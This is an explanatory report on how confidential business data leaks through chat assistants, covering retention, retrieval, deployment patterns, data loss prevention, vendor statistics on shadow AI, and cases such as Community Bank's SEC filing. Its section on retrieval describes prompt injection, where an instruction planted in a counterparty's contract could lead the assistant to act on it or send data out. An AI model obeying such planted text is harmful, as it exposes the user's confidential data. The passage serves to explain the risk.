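# How confidential business data leaks through chat assistants, and how companies have responded

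## What happens to a confidential document once it is given to a chat assistant?

A chat assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They answer typed requests, and many can read uploaded files or search a company's email and databases. Companies use them to check spreadsheets, compare contracts and sort customer records, so confidential material now goes every day to computers run by another company. Many of the figures on how often this goes wrong come from firms that sell security software, so it is worth checking what each one counted.

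Suppose an analyst is working on the unannounced purchase of a company called Fabrikam, a fictional name from Microsoft's documentation. The analyst gives an assistant a spreadsheet that values Fabrikam and a draft of the purchase contract, and asks for errors in the spreadsheet and unusual clauses in the contract. By the time the answer arrives, within a minute or so, there are several copies of both documents, and different people control them.

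### Where the copies go

The analyst's browser holds the first copy, and other software may be able to see it there. Browser extensions are small add-on programs, and some have permission to read the pages a user opens, including a chat window. In Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), 17.7% of users at companies with 1,000 to 2,500 employees had an AI extension installed, compared with 9.5% at larger companies. Among AI extensions, 41.9% requested scripting access, which lets an extension run its own code inside a web page, versus 15.4% of all extensions. The data come from LayerX, a security firm that Akamai has bought, and Akamai sells protection against this risk. The figures cover installations and permissions, and don't measure how many extensions actually copy what people type.

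The files go from the browser to the provider. OpenAI keeps content from personal ChatGPT accounts on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. If web search is on, a small part of the request may also go to a search engine. In a Microsoft example nearly identical to the analyst's situation, a user writes that the company is considering an acquisition of Fabrikam and asks for a financial summary, and Copilot sends the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials" to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Copilot removes anything that identifies the user or the employer and doesn't send the word "acquisition", so the queries alone reveal very little.

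However, Copilot can also draw search terms from a document that the user has open or names in the prompt. In another of Microsoft's examples, Copilot takes the phrase "clean energy policy" from an internal strategy paper and uses it in a Bing query. Microsoft promises to treat such queries as confidential and not to train models on them, but they are not covered by its data protection addendum, the contract that governs how it handles customers' data, or by its commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. Web search is on by default for most customers, but administrators can switch it off.

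The conversation is saved in the analyst's history, where it stays until the analyst deletes it or the employer's retention policy removes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI then schedules the chat for erasure within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or has a security or legal reason to keep it. If the valuation model was also saved to the account's Library, a separate file store, deleting the conversation does not delete the spreadsheet.

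Other providers keep data from personal accounts for different periods. Anthropic also erases deleted chats within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*, but if the user allows training, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Google automatically deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. But it keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, and the user cannot delete them.

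People read some of these conversations. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. OpenAI and Google ask users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers receive them, but the text itself can still identify the companies involved, as in a draft contract that names both parties.

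OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts by default. Users can opt out, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can still release the entire conversation for training. Users also cannot remove what a model has already learnt. A trained model does not keep files, but it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, cites several studies in which attackers extracted such text. Memorisation increases with model size and falls when developers remove repeated passages, so a contract that appears once in an enormous training set is probably hard to recover, though the analyst has no way to check. OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, but that category does not include business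 data such as bid prices.

If the analyst let ChatGPT fetch the contract from Google Drive instead of uploading it, the fetched text becomes part of the saved conversation. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, disconnecting Drive afterwards stops further access, but only deleting the conversation removes the text already fetched.

The analyst might also send a colleague a link to the chat. If the link comes from a personal account, anyone who obtains it can read the conversation, and OpenAI offers no expiry date. For a time in 2025, users could also choose to make a shared chat visible to search engines. Fast Company found thousands of these chats in Google's results, some with enough detail to help identify the user, and OpenAI withdrew the option, as Morris reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (2025). Links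 from a company workspace open only for people inside that workspace, but OpenAI warns that they can include messages added after the link was shared. If the analyst shares a chat that contains only the spreadsheet and adds the contract the next day, the colleague may see both.

### How an assistant finds files on its own

Many assistants don't need the upload because they are connected to the company's email, files, chats or customer records and can search them. The analyst can just ask whether the Fabrikam valuation looks right. Bhatt and colleagues describe the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation.

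The system first builds an index by converting each message or document, or each piece of one, into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the analyst types a request, the system converts it in the same way and finds the *k* closest entries in the index, where *k* is set by the designers. It places those passages before the request and sends everything to the model. The model doesn't store the company's files, so for each answer it has only the passages that the search added to its prompt. Because the search matches meaning, it can find a file without anyone knowing the file's name or location, which makes the method attractive but is also part of the danger.

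The model receives the provider's standing instructions, the analyst's question, the retrieved passages and the draft contract as one stream of text, and it processes all of them in the same way. Developers can tag the parts by origin, a technique called spotlighting, but Bhatt and colleagues class it among the defences that work only with some probability, because nothing inside the model enforces the tags. This matters for the Fabrikam contract because the seller's lawyers drafted part of it. If their draft contained a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model would receive it alongside the analyst's request and might act on it. Planting text for this purpose is called prompt injection.

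### Four ways to deploy an assistant

How many of these copies the company can see or delete depends on the deployment pattern, meaning whose account the employee uses, which data the assistant can reach, what outside content it reads and where it can send its output.

| Pattern | Who holds the copies | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account | The provider, under consumer terms | The employee, and the provider under its own rules |
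| Enterprise account | The provider, under a contract with the employer | The employer's administrators |
| Connected assistant | The provider, which may also hold an index of company files | Administrators, and whoever sets the permissions on each file |
| Platform the company builds | The company, and the model provider for as long as the contract allows | The company's own engineers |

With a personal account, the employer cannot search the Fabrikam chat, set its retention period or remove it when the analyst resigns. If the employer never approved the tool, the analyst's use of it is called shadow AI. A work email address on the account does not show that the employer manages it. Akamai found that 14.4% of conversations under corporate logins ran on personal subscriptions. It also says the providers were training on the data in those accounts. That is too strong as a general claim, because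 users of ChatGPT and Claude can turn training off.

An enterprise account adds a contract with the provider and a company login. OpenAI does not train on business data by default, and its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists further controls for qualifying customers, who can decide how long OpenAI keeps their data, hold their own encryption keys and assign permissions by group. Copies of the data still exist, though, and there may be more of them. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* traces the path of a request through Copilot Chat, the version that cannot search company files by itself. Before the user sees an answer, the service logs the prompt and response in Exchange, the company's mail system, so that auditors and lawyers can find them later. Any file the user uploads goes into that user's OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage. The company controls all of this, but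 a valuation model that the deal team deletes from its own folder can remain in the analyst's OneDrive, and its figures can remain in the log.

What happens to a document that a connected assistant can reach depends largely on whether the provider copies the files in advance. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes both designs. In the ordinary design, ChatGPT queries the company's file store when a user makes a request and keeps only the passages that enter the conversation. In the "sync" design, it collects the content that an administrator has authorised, cuts it into chunks, stores the chunks and their index in encrypted form, and refreshes them every hour. The Fabrikam folder may therefore be on OpenAI's servers before anyone asks about it. An individual who disconnects does not necessarily end the copying, because a sync managed by the workspace can continue for other authorised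 users.

OpenAI and Microsoft both limit a connected assistant to content the user already has permission to open. Microsoft runs Copilot's searches through Microsoft Graph, its gateway to a customer's mail, chats and documents, and applies the signed-in user's permissions to each search. OpenAI's sync design copies permissions along with the files and updates them hourly, so someone who leaves the deal team might still find its documents through ChatGPT for up to about an hour. A larger weakness is oversharing, where many files are open to staff who don't need them, because the assistant can use those files too. Administrators can also add custom apps to ChatGPT, and OpenAI advises organisations to treat anything sent to such an app's servers as shared externally.

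A company that builds its own platform typically writes an internal chat page that sends each request to a model through the provider's API, the interface that lets one program call another. The company then owns the conversation history, the logs and any index, but the provider still receives every request. OpenAI offers qualifying API customers zero data retention, a contract setting under which it does not store prompts and answers after responding. The company still has its own copies and is solely responsible for protecting them.

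Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own documents. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this undoes file permissions, because anyone who can query the model can draw on whatever it learned from them. They propose a strict rule that gives a user access to the model only if that user may open every document in its training set. Under this rule, a model fine-tuned on the Fabrikam files would be available only to the deal team. A looser rule would make the model useful to more people, but it would also let a colleague outside the team ask about the price. Microsoft has built a first version of the strict rule into Copilot Tuning, its fine-tuning product.

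### Labels and data loss prevention

Companies have extended two older document controls to chat assistants. One is the sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email that other software should obey. Where the label also encrypts the file, Microsoft has Copilot respect the rights that the encryption grants to each user. The label protects only the file, so it doesn't cover three clauses of the contract that the analyst retypes into a personal account.

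Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive data leaving approved systems and logs or blocks it. According to Akamai, traditional DLP is designed for data that moves by email, file transfer, cloud storage or web upload, and it searches for exact matches, document fingerprints, fixed patterns and listed words. It would have a fair chance of catching the whole contract. It would miss a question in the analyst's own words, such as whether eleven times earnings is too much for Fabrikam, unless someone had put Fabrikam on the list, and that would mean telling the people who keep the list about a secret deal. Akamai has a commercial interest in the conclusion that older DLP falls short, but Bhatt and colleagues, who are not selling a replacement, identify a related gap: DLP cannot determine whether a fine-tuned model's answer derives from documents that the reader has no right to open.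 Vendors are extending the tools. In 2026, for example, Microsoft began previewing a DLP policy that keeps Copilot from using prompts with sensitive information for web search.

### Exposure, leak and breach

Reports on this subject use "exposure", "leak" and "breach" loosely. An exposure means that someone who should not have the data could reach it, and a leak means that such a person did get it. If the analyst posts a link to the Fabrikam chat where strangers might find it, that is an exposure. It becomes a leak once a rival bidder opens the chat. Akamai uses "leak" more broadly, to include the upload itself. Each law or questionnaire defines "breach" in its own way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, reserves the term for personal data, so its definition would cover the theft of the target's payroll but not of the bid price on the next sheet of the same workbook.

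The Fabrikam documents can get out by five routes. The first is unapproved use, when the analyst pastes them into an account the company doesn't know about. The second is internal disclosure, which can happen without anyone misbehaving, when an approved assistant answers an employee outside the deal team from a file whose permissions were too broad. The third is outside manipulation, when an attacker gets the assistant to send data out, perhaps through the wording of the contract itself. The fourth is a failure in the system that holds the chats, through a software bug, a break-in or a badly designed sharing option. The fifth is legal compulsion, since a court can order a provider to preserve or hand over conversations. For that reason, OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days has an exception for legal requirements.

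## How much confidential data do employees put into assistants?

Nobody has measured how much confidential data employees across the economy put into assistants. The available figures come from surveys of security managers and from data that security software automatically collects from its customers' browsers, devices and networks. One vendor finds sensitive data in nearly 40% of employees' interactions with AI tools, while another's figures work out to under 3% of prompts. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each firm counted and whose employees it monitored.

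### How many employees use AI tools

The most quoted figure comes from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study in which the American telecoms company Verizon pools incident records from almost a hundred contributors. It found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. "Regularly" here means only that they accessed an AI platform at least once every 15 days.

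The 45% is the share of employees who frequently use AI tools, "authorized or not" in the words of Verizon's executive summary. People still quote it as the share who use AI without permission. Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), contains the same mistake. Its opening summary says "unapproved 'shadow AI'" tripled to 45%, though a later paragraph gives the same number for frequent use of AI tools in general. LayerX, the browser-security firm whose data Akamai uses, and the trade site Verdict repeated the mistake. If a company gave everyone an enterprise account and they all used it weekly, it would score 100% on Verizon's measure but might have no shadow AI.

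Other firms find fewer AI users than Verizon does. Cyberhaven, which tracks how data moves between applications, drew on 222 customers for its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), which puts AI users at 33.4% of employees in the median company. Akamai reports that 18% of employees use AI weekly and 30% monthly. Netskope, which inspects cloud and web traffic, has the lowest figure. According to Electronics Media, its *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026) found that only 15% of workers use generative AI in a given month. Verizon counts people who use AI every fortnight, and they would all count as monthly users too, so Akamai and Netskope must be observing different workforces from Verizon's or recognising different things as AI.

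Verizon's 45% figure may also come from a narrower sample than it seems. CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction*, a weak source, attributes it to browser telemetry from one security vendor, Keep Aware. If that is right, the figure describes only Keep Aware's customers, even though Verizon's report draws on a hundred contributors.

### How much of what they enter is sensitive

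Cyberhaven found sensitive data in 39.7% of interactions with AI tools, counting both prompts and copy-paste actions. It estimates that the average employee enters sensitive data once every three days. Each customer sets its own rules for what counts as sensitive, and Cyberhaven left out only customers that mark all their data that way, so a company that marks 90% of its files stays in the sample. If that company's rules covered the whole finance folder, an employee who pasted in the summer party budget would count the same as the Fabrikam analyst.

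Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) implies a far lower rate. The firm sells a browser extension that monitors what employees send to AI tools and sorts it into categories such as code, legal text and merger data. During 2025 it detected 579,113 instances of sensitive data in 22,458,240 prompts and file uploads, or about 2.6%. That total includes 4.1 million prompts to translation tools and 2.1 million to design tools, where sensitive data is rare, but removing both raises the rate only to about 3.5%. The mix of tools therefore explains little of the fifteenfold gap with Cyberhaven, and differences in how the two firms define "sensitive" probably explain much more.

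The share of prompts that Harmonic Security found to contain confidential data has dropped from report to report. It was 8.5% in the last quarter of 2024 (Campus Technology's *Study*, 2025), 6.7% in the first quarter of 2025 (Cloud Wars) and 4.37% in the second (Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure*, 2025). The drop doesn't necessarily mean employees have become more careful, because the sample also changed. The second-quarter analysis covered a million prompts across some 300 tools, compared with 22 million across 665 tools for the full year.

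Uploaded files are much riskier than typed prompts. According to Harmonic Security's *GenAI in the Enterprise* (2025), about 22% of uploaded files contained sensitive data in the second quarter of 2025, and 26.38% did in the third. In the second quarter, files made up only 13.9% of the cases the extension flagged but accounted for 75.3% of the customer profiles and 79.7% of the stored credit card details. This may be because employees keep customer records in spreadsheets and rarely type them out.

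The widely shared figure in the title of Underhill (2025), *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, is wrong. The article covers a 2025 report by LayerX, and its body gives 77% as ChatGPT's share of visits to online language models. About 18% of employees paste data into AI tools, and a little over half of those pastes contain corporate information, so no more than 18% of employees pasted company data. Only 45% of employees used AI at all, so even if 77% of AI users pasted something, they would be about a third of employees, and plenty of pasted text is harmless.

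Other firms publish counts of flagged events, usually without a total to divide them by. Netskope's average customer recorded 223 a month, and the top quarter recorded 2,100, according to ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*. ITPro describes these as incidents of users sending sensitive data to AI apps, Electronics Media calls them "attempts", and SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026) calls them breaches. The difference matters because an attempt that the software blocked never reached the assistant.

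Verizon's pooled DLP data contains 858,440 events in which employees sent data to AI tools that their employers did not trust. It also contains 4,280,149 events caused by insiders without malicious intent. If the second count includes the first, AI tools account for about a fifth of those events. A DLP event alone is not a breach, which Verizon defines as a confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party.

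Zscaler, which inspects its customers' web traffic in its own cloud, has the largest totals. Infosecurity Magazine reported in June 2026 that the firm's customers sent 18,033 terabytes to AI tools during 2025, 93% more than the year before, and that Zscaler logged 410 million data loss prevention (DLP) violations involving ChatGPT, up 99%. The terabytes cover enterprise data of every kind, although the magazine's opening line calls the data "sensitive". Grammarly, which checks text as people type it, accounted for 38% of the transfers and ChatGPT for 21%. Violations grew at almost the same rate as data volume, which suggests that employees sent more of everything and that the sensitive share stayed about the same. Growth in Zscaler's customer base would also raise both numbers.

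BlackFog, which sells software against data theft, surveyed security leaders about AI tools. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, reported that 47% had experienced sensitive data exposure through an AI tool at their organisation, and that 77% of those incidents involved a tool the company had approved (a figure unrelated to LayerX's 77%). The 47% is a share of security leaders, so one pasted address list counts as much as a year of uploads. Only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so some who reported no exposure may have missed it. The finding about approved tools is evidence against the common assumption that banning unapproved ones would solve most of the problem.

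### Financial, legal and customer data

Few sources separate the kinds of data in the Fabrikam workbook and contract. The table lists the closest ones. In the Harmonic Security rows for 2025, "financial" means forecasts, investment portfolios and sales pipelines, and "legal and deals" means legal text, merger documents and settlements. The third-quarter figures for those two groups and for code come from multiplying the published shares within each group.

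| Source and what it counted | Financial | Legal and deals | Customer | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus Technology on late 2024, risky prompts | 14.9%, together with legal | in the financial figure | 45.8% | 5.6%, with access keys |
| Harmonic Security, third quarter of 2025, sensitive data without generic code | 21% | 35% | 3% | 16% |
| Harmonic Security, all of 2025, sensitive data | 16.6% | 38.5% | not separated | 30.3% |
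| Cyberhaven, 2025, all data entered | 4.2% | not separated | 14.5% (sales data) | 8.3% |

The strangest change is in the customer column, where customer data fell from 45.8% to 3% of what one vendor considered sensitive between two reports less than a year apart. Employees can't have changed their habits that fast. The vendor more likely changed its customers, its categories or its detectors, and a company that planned its training around the first figure would have been badly misled. Legal and financial material showed some stability within 2025, together making up more than half of the sensitive data in both of the vendor's counts.

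Source code is the most common type of data in several datasets. It led Verizon's data loss prevention (DLP) events by a large margin, ahead of images and structured data, while research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of events. It was also the largest type in Harmonic Security's annual count, at 26.5%, ahead of legal text at 22.3%. But Harmonic says a short snippet may be routine, and when it left generic code out of its third-quarter count, legal text came out ahead. Cyberhaven found more sales data (14.5%) and research (10.7%) than code, but its categories cover everything employees enter, sensitive or not, so they reflect AI use by department more than the data at risk. More than 60% of employees in engineering departments use AI tools, nearly 20 percentage points more than in marketing, the next highest, so code will probably rank high wherever the sample includes many developers.

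Netskope's categories produce another ranking. According to ITPro, regulated data, which includes personal, financial and health information, made up 54% of Netskope's AI policy violations. In a European edition that combines AI tools with personal cloud apps, the share was 59%, with source code at 15%, intellectual property at 13% and passwords and keys at 12%, according to MSP Channel's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*. None of these categories obviously fits the Fabrikam contract. It would have to go under intellectual property or go uncounted, so Netskope's list doesn't show that employees rarely share legal documents.

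Some of the legal material goes to translation tools, which security teams may not think of as assistants. Harmonic Security found sensitive data in only 0.3% of 4.1 million translation prompts, but that still came to 10,541 instances. Of this sensitive data, 33% was legal text and 21% concerned mergers.

### How many use personal accounts

Verizon found that 67% of AI users on company devices used non-corporate accounts. In Akamai's data, 47.11% of conversations took place under personal identities. Cyberhaven traced 32.3% of ChatGPT use to personal accounts. These are shares of different things (users, conversations and ChatGPT use), although articles quote them as competing estimates of the same quantity.

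Suppose a company has 100 AI users. Thirty-three use only the enterprise account and hold 20 conversations a month each. The other 67 hold 10 each, including 6 in a personal account. So 67% of users use a personal account at least some of the time, but 30% of conversations (402 of 1,330) take place in one. In real companies, a small group of heavy users produces much of the activity, so their choice of account affects the share of conversations far more than the share of users.

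Differences in units don't account for all of the variation. Netskope and Verizon both counted people, yet their figures are 20 points apart, with Netskope at 47%, including those who also used company-approved tools. Akamai found that more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations ran under personal identities, nearly double Cyberhaven's 32.3% for the same product. The likeliest reason is that the two firms' customers differ. Most ChatGPT use will be corporate at a company that has bought licences for everybody, and nearly all of it will be personal at one that has bought none. Akamai's result for Gemini Enterprise, which Google sells to organisations, is consistent with this explanation, since 98.15% of those conversations ran under corporate identities.

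Akamai's 47.11% figure for personal accounts excludes personal subscriptions under work email addresses. Including them raises the share outside an employer's contract to about 55%.

The vendors themselves confuse shares of users with shares of usage. Cyberhaven lists among its key findings that one-third of employees use personal accounts, but the body of its report gives shares of usage, ranging from 24.9% for Gemini to 60.9% for Perplexity. LayerX, summarizing Verizon's findings, changed 67% of users to two-thirds of activity.

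The number of employees using personal accounts may have grown even though Verizon's percentage fell from 72% a year earlier, because regular users tripled over the same period. If the percentages apply to those regular users, about 11% of all employees were using personal accounts in the earlier year and about 30% in the later one.

Only Harmonic Security comes close to measuring where sensitive data went, which is the most useful thing to know for confidentiality. Free personal accounts received 98,034 of the 579,113 sensitive instances it recorded in 2025, or 16.9%. The true share for personal accounts is probably higher, because the firm tracked plan types for only five providers and did not count personal subscriptions that employees pay for. The measured share is still far below 67%. Employees may be keeping their more sensitive work in company accounts, or companies that buy Harmonic's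 extension may also be more likely to buy assistant licences.

### What the detectors miss and flag wrongly

Older DLP, which matches fixed patterns, works best on data such as payment card numbers. Each number has a standard length and a check digit, so the software can find one in a long prompt. It also flags the dummy card numbers that developers use for testing, which pass the same check, and it misses real numbers in screenshots unless it can read images. Regulated data contains many such patterns, which may partly explain why it ranks so high among the violations Netskope reports and why contracts do not appear there at all.

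Newer detectors classify text by its subject, so they can recognise a merger document that contains no telltale number. But the subject doesn't show whether the text is confidential. A lawyer's question about a published judgment and a client's settlement terms pasted into a chat are both legal text. Harmonic Security advises its customers to distinguish public legal research from confidential client matters, but its annual count doesn't separate the two, so the 128,918 instances of "legal discourse" it reports could include a great deal of harmless research.

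Detectors also judge prompts mostly one at a time. If the Fabrikam analyst asks about a price multiple on Monday, a competition filing on Tuesday and a closing date on Wednesday, each question looks ordinary, but together they describe the deal. Akamai makes this point about fragmented prompts in general. Counts of sensitive prompts can therefore be too low for the strategic information that companies most want to protect.

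Some use of assistants goes unmeasured. Harmonic Security's extension records only what happens in the browser, so it misses phone apps and programs that call a model directly. Verizon's account figures cover company devices, so they leave out personal ones. Cloud Wars reported that Kirstie Tiernan, a board member at the accounting firm BDO, described a client meeting where many employees had brought two laptops, one from the company and a personal one for unapproved AI tools.

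Most of these firms sell products to prevent such leaks, so alarming figures help their sales. When LayerX published its 2025 figures, Or Eshed ran the company; he presented the 2026 data as a vice president of Akamai. This does not show that anyone invented a number, and the sales interest is easier to see in what the firms emphasise. Harmonic Security, for example, opened its third-quarter report with the rising share of sensitive files and did not give the rate for prompts, which had been falling.

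The samples are also biased because all the telemetry comes from companies that paid for monitoring, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Harmonic Security suggests that its customers may be more careful about security than most, which would make its figures too low for companies in general. A company may also buy monitoring because it already suspects a problem, which would make the figures too high.

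The vendors' use of the word "exposure" may exaggerate the problem more than either bias does. In the second quarter of 2025, 47.8% of the sensitive prompts and files that Harmonic Security found went through ChatGPT Enterprise. Some of those uploads may have broken company rules, but many probably came from employees using the approved tool for the work their employer had bought it for. None of these firms tracked the data after it reached the provider, so their counts do not measure how often it then reached someone unauthorized. IBM's annual study instead examines companies that had breaches.

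## What has happened when staff used unapproved tools?

Security firms have counted many uploads of sensitive data to personal accounts, but very few employers have publicly described such an upload. One of the most detailed descriptions comes from a small American bank, which had to disclose an upload to its investors in May 2026.

### Community Bank

On 5 May 2026, Community Bank, which has branches in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia, learned that someone had handled customer information with an unauthorised AI application. The bank began an investigation with outside cybersecurity advisers. On 7 May its parent, CB Financial Services, a listed company with $1.66 billion in assets, decided that the incident was material, which in securities law means important to investors. The parent company filed a public report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 11 May.

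According to CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the data included customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, which American lenders use to check who is applying for credit. Accounts, payments and the bank's core systems kept working throughout. The company did not name the application or say how many customers' data was involved.

The filing did not mention an employee or an upload either. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that analysed the filing on 28 May, wrote that the exposure came "presumably" from an employee who wanted to handle customer information more efficiently. Other commentators left out "presumably". Zeller, in *Community Bank*, went further and wrote that the employee had used the AI "to access" customer information. That would be a different kind of incident, in which the software itself accessed the bank's records. Zeller is general counsel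 of JetStream Security, which sells AI security products.

The bank gave more detail in June. According to *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026), an employee uploaded the data to the application, and the bank says it contacted the vendor before a model could train on the data. If that is right, this upload will not cause any future model to reproduce those Social Security numbers. But the bank's assurance does not establish whether the vendor's staff read the data or how long the vendor kept copies. It is also the bank's own account, given while law firms were looking for customers to represent.

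### Why one upload counted as a material incident

Since 2023, Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K has required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. Wilson Sonsini stresses that the four days run from the decision that the incident is material, not from its discovery. CB Financial therefore had until Wednesday 13 May and filed two business days early. It would have met the deadline even if the four days had run from the day of discovery.

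American courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. There is no fixed monetary threshold, and the incident need not involve a hacker. Wilson Sonsini reads Item 1.05 as covering employees' misuse of technology when the confidential information at risk is sensitive and extensive enough.

CB Financial gave those reasons, the volume and sensitivity of the data. An employee can upload ten thousand customer records as easily as ten, so the number of people who broke the rules is a poor measure of the incident's size. A name, birth date and Social Security number together are often enough to impersonate someone. Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar* quotes Andrew Hoog of Board Cybersecurity, who called the combination "a full identity-theft starter kit". Customers cannot change a date of birth and can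 seldom get a new Social Security number, so the risk to them lasts for years.

In the same filing the company wrote that it expected no material effect on its finances. Both statements can be true, because investors may reasonably care about lawsuits, regulators and customers' trust before any of these changes the accounts. The accounts have not changed much so far. CB Financial Services (2026) reported net income of $4.3 million for the second quarter, up from $3.9 million in the first, and did not mention the incident in its results. Spending on contracted services was $54,000 higher than a year earlier because of outsourced information security, which the company did not link to the upload. Customer deposits, excluding those bought through brokers, grew by $69.5 million, but a new treasury service brought in $56.5 million of deposits over the same period, so it is hard to tell from the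 total how ordinary account holders reacted. The quarter ended only eight weeks after the discovery, which is early for legal costs to appear.

CB Financial made its own decision to file, and no regulator or court has said that it had to. Wilson Sonsini describes the filing as the first under Item 1.05 to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool, so management had no precedent to follow. A cautious company might file even where the rule did not require it, because investors can sue over an undisclosed incident. The case is good evidence that an upload of this kind can be material, but weaker evidence about smaller ones. If the file had held ten customers' details, investors would probably not have needed to know.

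Separate laws might still have required CB Financial to notify the ten customers. The company wrote that it was notifying customers under federal and state law and was in contact with banking regulators. According to Wilson Sonsini, most state data breach laws allow 30 to 90 days for notice after a breach is discovered or determined, and many also require notice to the state's attorney general or another authority. Counted from 5 May, those deadlines would fall between 4 June and 3 August.

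Banks also have duties before any incident occurs. The Safeguards Rule under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial institutions, requires them to run a security programme that protects customer information. An employee's upload to an outside AI service may itself be a failure of that programme. Wilson Sonsini expects bank examiners to ask whether an institution had policies against unauthorised AI tools and the technical means to detect and prevent their use.

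By 28 May several law firms had announced that they were investigating claims on behalf of the bank's customers. Some states let each victim of a breach collect a set sum without proving harm. In a case under such a law, the cost would depend largely on the number of affected customers, which the bank has not published. Wilson Sonsini sells advice on these matters and has reason to present the risks broadly, but the notification duties are the same as after a conventional theft of customer records.

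### Source code, flood victims and government contracts

In the best-known earlier case, which involved no customers, Samsung engineers put proprietary source code into ChatGPT in 2023. Samsung then banned the tool. OpenAI received the code, but there is no public evidence that it reached a competitor.

The Australian state of New South Wales has published much more about an upload by one of its temporary workers. After floods in 2022, it set up the Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program, which offers to buy back flood-prone homes, help pay for rebuilding or make houses more resilient, such as by raising them. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, the worker, at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, which runs the programme, uploaded a spreadsheet from it to ChatGPT, which the authority had not authorised.

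The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. When the authority announced the breach on 6 October, it estimated that up to 3,000 people were affected, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. About a week later it revised the figure to 2,031, according to Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025). The spreadsheet had about six rows for each affected person, probably because many applicants had several entries or some rows held no personal data.

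The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* lists names, contact details, addresses, dates of birth, sensitive health information and some comments on people's finances among the data in the file. The file held no bank details and no passport, driver's licence, Medicare or tax numbers. It would therefore be less useful to a thief than Community Bank's data for opening an account in someone else's name, but applicants may mind more that their health information was exposed.

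It is less clear whether anyone else saw the file. In its first statement, the authority said it had no evidence that the data had become public, but that this "cannot be ruled out". After a forensic investigation, it still had no evidence of publication or of access by a third party. It must mean a third party other than OpenAI, since it also describes ChatGPT as a third-party platform. The state's cybersecurity agency searches the internet and the dark web for the data. These searches might find a copy that somebody had posted or offered for sale, but they could not detect a reviewer reading the file at OpenAI or a stranger logging in to the worker's account. The searches alone would not justify the authority's view that the risk of misuse is low, but that view seems reasonable because nobody has reported a break-in and the upload was probably one file among a great many.

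In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The news site Politico reported this on 27 January 2026, citing four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. According to the American Bazaar's (2026) summary of Politico's report, none of the files was classified, but they included documents marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive material that the government does not intend to release. The harm depends heavily on whether the documents contained prices, bidders' details or descriptions of security systems, which the reports do not establish.

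Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT was not strictly shadow AI, because he had permission. The department blocked ChatGPT for its other employees at the time, and CISA described his access as "short-term and limited". His permission did not necessarily cover every document he handled, so the uploads may still have broken the rules.

In a letter to Gottumukkala, Senate Judiciary Committee Chair Charles Grassley asked what the permission covered and requested a list and copies of the uploaded documents (Grassley, 2026). He also asked whether Politico's report was accurate, so the letter does not independently confirm it. The department had already reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security, and Grassley requested an unredacted copy of the findings, which suggests he had not seen them.

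### How quickly employers noticed, and what they could get back

Accounts of shadow AI often describe uploads that nobody notices for months. The published dates support that only in part.

| Case | Data went in | Employer noticed | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Bank | Date not disclosed | 5 May 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| NSW Reconstruction Authority | 12–15 March 2025 | Date not given in its account | 6 October 2025 |
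| CISA | Summer 2025 | August 2025 at the latest | 27 January 2026 |

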